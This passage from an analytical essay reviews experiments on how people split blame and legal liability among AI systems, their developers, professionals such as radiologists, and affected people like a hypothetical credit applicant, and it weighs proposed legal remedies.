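A second experiment, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately and found no significant effect on how much people blamed the AI or themselves. The earlier result may therefore have been due to chance, or it may depend on combining two kinds of explanation.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the best support for the claim about blaming the system. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether cars were worth more than 15,000 dollars, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and participants who found it more transparent put more responsibility on it. Those who did so were also more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But nobody was harmed, and participants never learned which answers were wrong. The link between transparency and responsibility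 is also only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not how transparent people found the AI.

Even if a system that gives reasons attracts more blame, its developer does not seem to be blamed less. In the experiments with Taylor, participants who justified blaming the machine by pointing to its own role gave the developer about 0.3 points more blame. In the second mushroom experiment, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. Many people seem to treat the software and its maker as a unit, or to hold the maker responsible for what the software does.

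### Blame of the person affected

None of these experiments measured whether explaining a decision to the affected person changes how much others blame her. Participants in the experiments with Taylor never rated Taylor. Participants in the mushroom experiments used the app themselves, so they were in the nurse's position rather than the patient's. In the second mushroom experiment, they rated the poisoned friend, who received the least blame, at 3.70 out of 7. But Mara and colleagues did not report whether that rating varied with the explanations, which were given to the participants and not to the friend.

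The claim that people blame whoever seems able to prevent a harm has much better support. A leading psychological model holds that, for unintended harm, people ask whether someone should have prevented it and whether they could have. Nguyen and colleagues tested this model on their mock jurors by comparing pairs of parties who had both unintentionally contributed to a harm. When jurors thought one party met more of these two conditions, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons. Random shares of fault would have produced this result in about 58 per cent.

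An explanation that seems to give Ana the power to correct her record could therefore lead people to blame her more, though it would probably also matter whether they thought she had a responsibility to check a bank's data.

People can be severe towards someone who ignored useful information, as one scenario in the mock-juror study shows. A man with a kidney condition asked a friend for help losing weight. The friend gave him an AI-generated diet that told anyone with such a condition to see a doctor first. The friend also suggested adding a weekly fast. The man followed the diet and fasted without seeing a doctor, and the fasting put him in hospital. The mock jurors assigned him 64 per cent of the fault on average, although the researchers had designed the case to suggest about half.

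That figure is weak evidence about Ana. The man received a warning with exact instructions before the harm. The researchers had also told participants that he should have been careful with his health, and no comparison group read the same story without the warning.

A better experiment would give everyone Ana's story and change only the bank's letter. One group would read that the bank gave no reason. A second would read a reason that sounded helpful but was too vague to use, such as that her "financial profile" fell short. A third would read a letter that named the unpaid phone bill, and a fourth would read the same letter with instructions for disputing the bill. In every version, Ana would do nothing and lose 3,000 euros.

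Participants would rate separately how much they blamed Ana, the bank, the scoring company and the developer of the bank's software. They would also rate how well they thought Ana understood the decision and how much they thought she could have done to change it. They would then divide the 3,000 euros among the four parties.

The useless letter would be the most important test. If people blamed Ana more after reading it, the mere appearance of an explanation would be misleading them, which is the concern raised in the 2022 article. If blame rose only when the letter named the phone bill, people would be responding to a real opportunity to avoid the loss, much as courts do when they apply the rule on mitigation. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the first mushroom experiment would require about 250 people in each group, or 1,000 in total.

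Half of the participants could also imagine being Ana, while the other half judge her from outside. *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) similarly compared actors and observers, with 321 participants. This comparison matters because people who blame themselves may never complain, whatever outsiders think. Adding it would double the number of participants to 2,000.

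### Mock jurors and radiologists

The evidence about professionals who disagree with AI is more direct. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public whether a radiologist was liable for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. One group heard nothing about AI. The other four groups differed in whether they heard that the AI had found the problem and whether they learned how often it made mistakes.

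Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found what the radiologist missed, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Learning the AI's error rates weakened this effect.

The error rates matter because a correct warning looks obvious afterwards. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and only five show a bleed. A radiologist who overrules a flag will usually be right, but jurors who hear only about the one fatal case cannot know that. Similar information could help Ana's defence. If most correction requests to the scoring company failed, her decision not to send one would look much less careless.

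The comparison is limited because radiologists are paid and trained to find abnormalities, while Ana has no professional duty to examine her credit file. Still, the result suggests that information about a particular mistake can increase blame of whoever could have acted on it, and that information about the system's general reliability can reduce it. A company that tells people only the reason for their own result leaves out the reliability information that might excuse them.

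The order in which the radiologist and the AI review a scan also affects blame. In a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, one group heard that the radiologist reviewed a brain scan after the AI had flagged it, and called it normal (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*). The other group heard that the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that how the hospital used the AI could make jurors less inclined to find the radiologist liable. AJMC (2026), a health care journal, cautions that the study cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would help when the AI misses the problem too.

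### From blame to liability

One objection to the 2022 article is that courts decide cases by legal tests rather than public opinion. In much of Europe, professional judges decide civil claims and give written reasons. A judge who wanted to reduce Ana's compensation would have to explain what she should have done and how much of her loss that would have prevented.

The objection is weaker where juries decide. Nguyen and colleagues trained participants to look for carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm, and let them continue only after they had answered practice questions correctly. More than a third still assigned fault to the software. The participants worked alone and online, and a real jury might correct some of these mistakes through discussion. But legal instructions do not remove first impressions.

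Another objection is that blame is not a fixed quantity. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame*, by Schoenherr and Thomson, reports experiments in which university students assigned operators, developers and AI shares of responsibility that added up to more than 100 per cent. People could therefore blame Ana a little more without blaming the scoring company any less.

However, a court that divides fault must make the shares add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a jury would have put 60 per cent of the fault on the scoring company and 40 per cent on the bank. If it then decides that Ana bears 20 per cent and reduces the other shares in proportion, the company's share falls to 48 per cent and the bank's to 32, and Ana loses 600 of her 3,000 euros. The danger the article describes is therefore greatest where jurors divide fault by percentage, as they do in much of the United States.

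The prediction about legislation has little support so far. The EU's new product liability rules and Colorado's 2026 law both focus on how companies bear the cost, and neither treats receiving an explanation as a reason to reduce compensation. Public opinion could still change the law slowly, but the experiments have not yet shown that the public blames affected people because they received an explanation.

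### Whether the proposed remedies would help

The 2022 article recommends that developers choose interpretable models, which people can follow directly, over models that need a separate explanation afterwards. An interpretable model would help Ana check that the stated reason was the real one, but it would not necessarily protect her from blame. If a bank publishes a simple table that takes 150 points off for a default, she may appear to have even more control than if she had received a vague letter about a complex model.

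Lima and colleagues also want companies to keep records of the decision to build a system, its design, testing and use, and any later investigation. They take this idea from a framework by the technology law scholar Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. Such records are a better answer because they would show who chose the data, who decided what the explanation would contain and who ignored a known weakness. A jury that saw them could consider whether someone other than Ana was to blame. But she would need a regulator or a court order to get them, so they would do little to help people who never sue.

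The third recommendation is binding regulation that sets out what developers, deployers and affected people must each do. The article leaves the details to later research but suggests that explanations might have to state that the software has no intentions. Since blaming the software does not seem to protect developers, this statement would probably achieve little.

A narrower rule would address the real risk. Receiving an explanation would not in itself count as evidence of carelessness, and a company seeking to reduce compensation would have to prove that the explanation revealed the error and gave the person a realistic way to correct it. European judges could largely reach this result under existing rules. American jurors would benefit more from an instruction stating the rule, though researchers would need to test whether they followed it.

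Nguyen and colleagues propose a different reform for harm from generative AI, which would make careless deployers and users each liable for the full award. This would protect a victim when jurors shift the software's share of the fault to a user who cannot pay. It would not help when jurors shift that share to the victim alone, which happened in 24 per cent of cases where a mock juror had blamed the AI.
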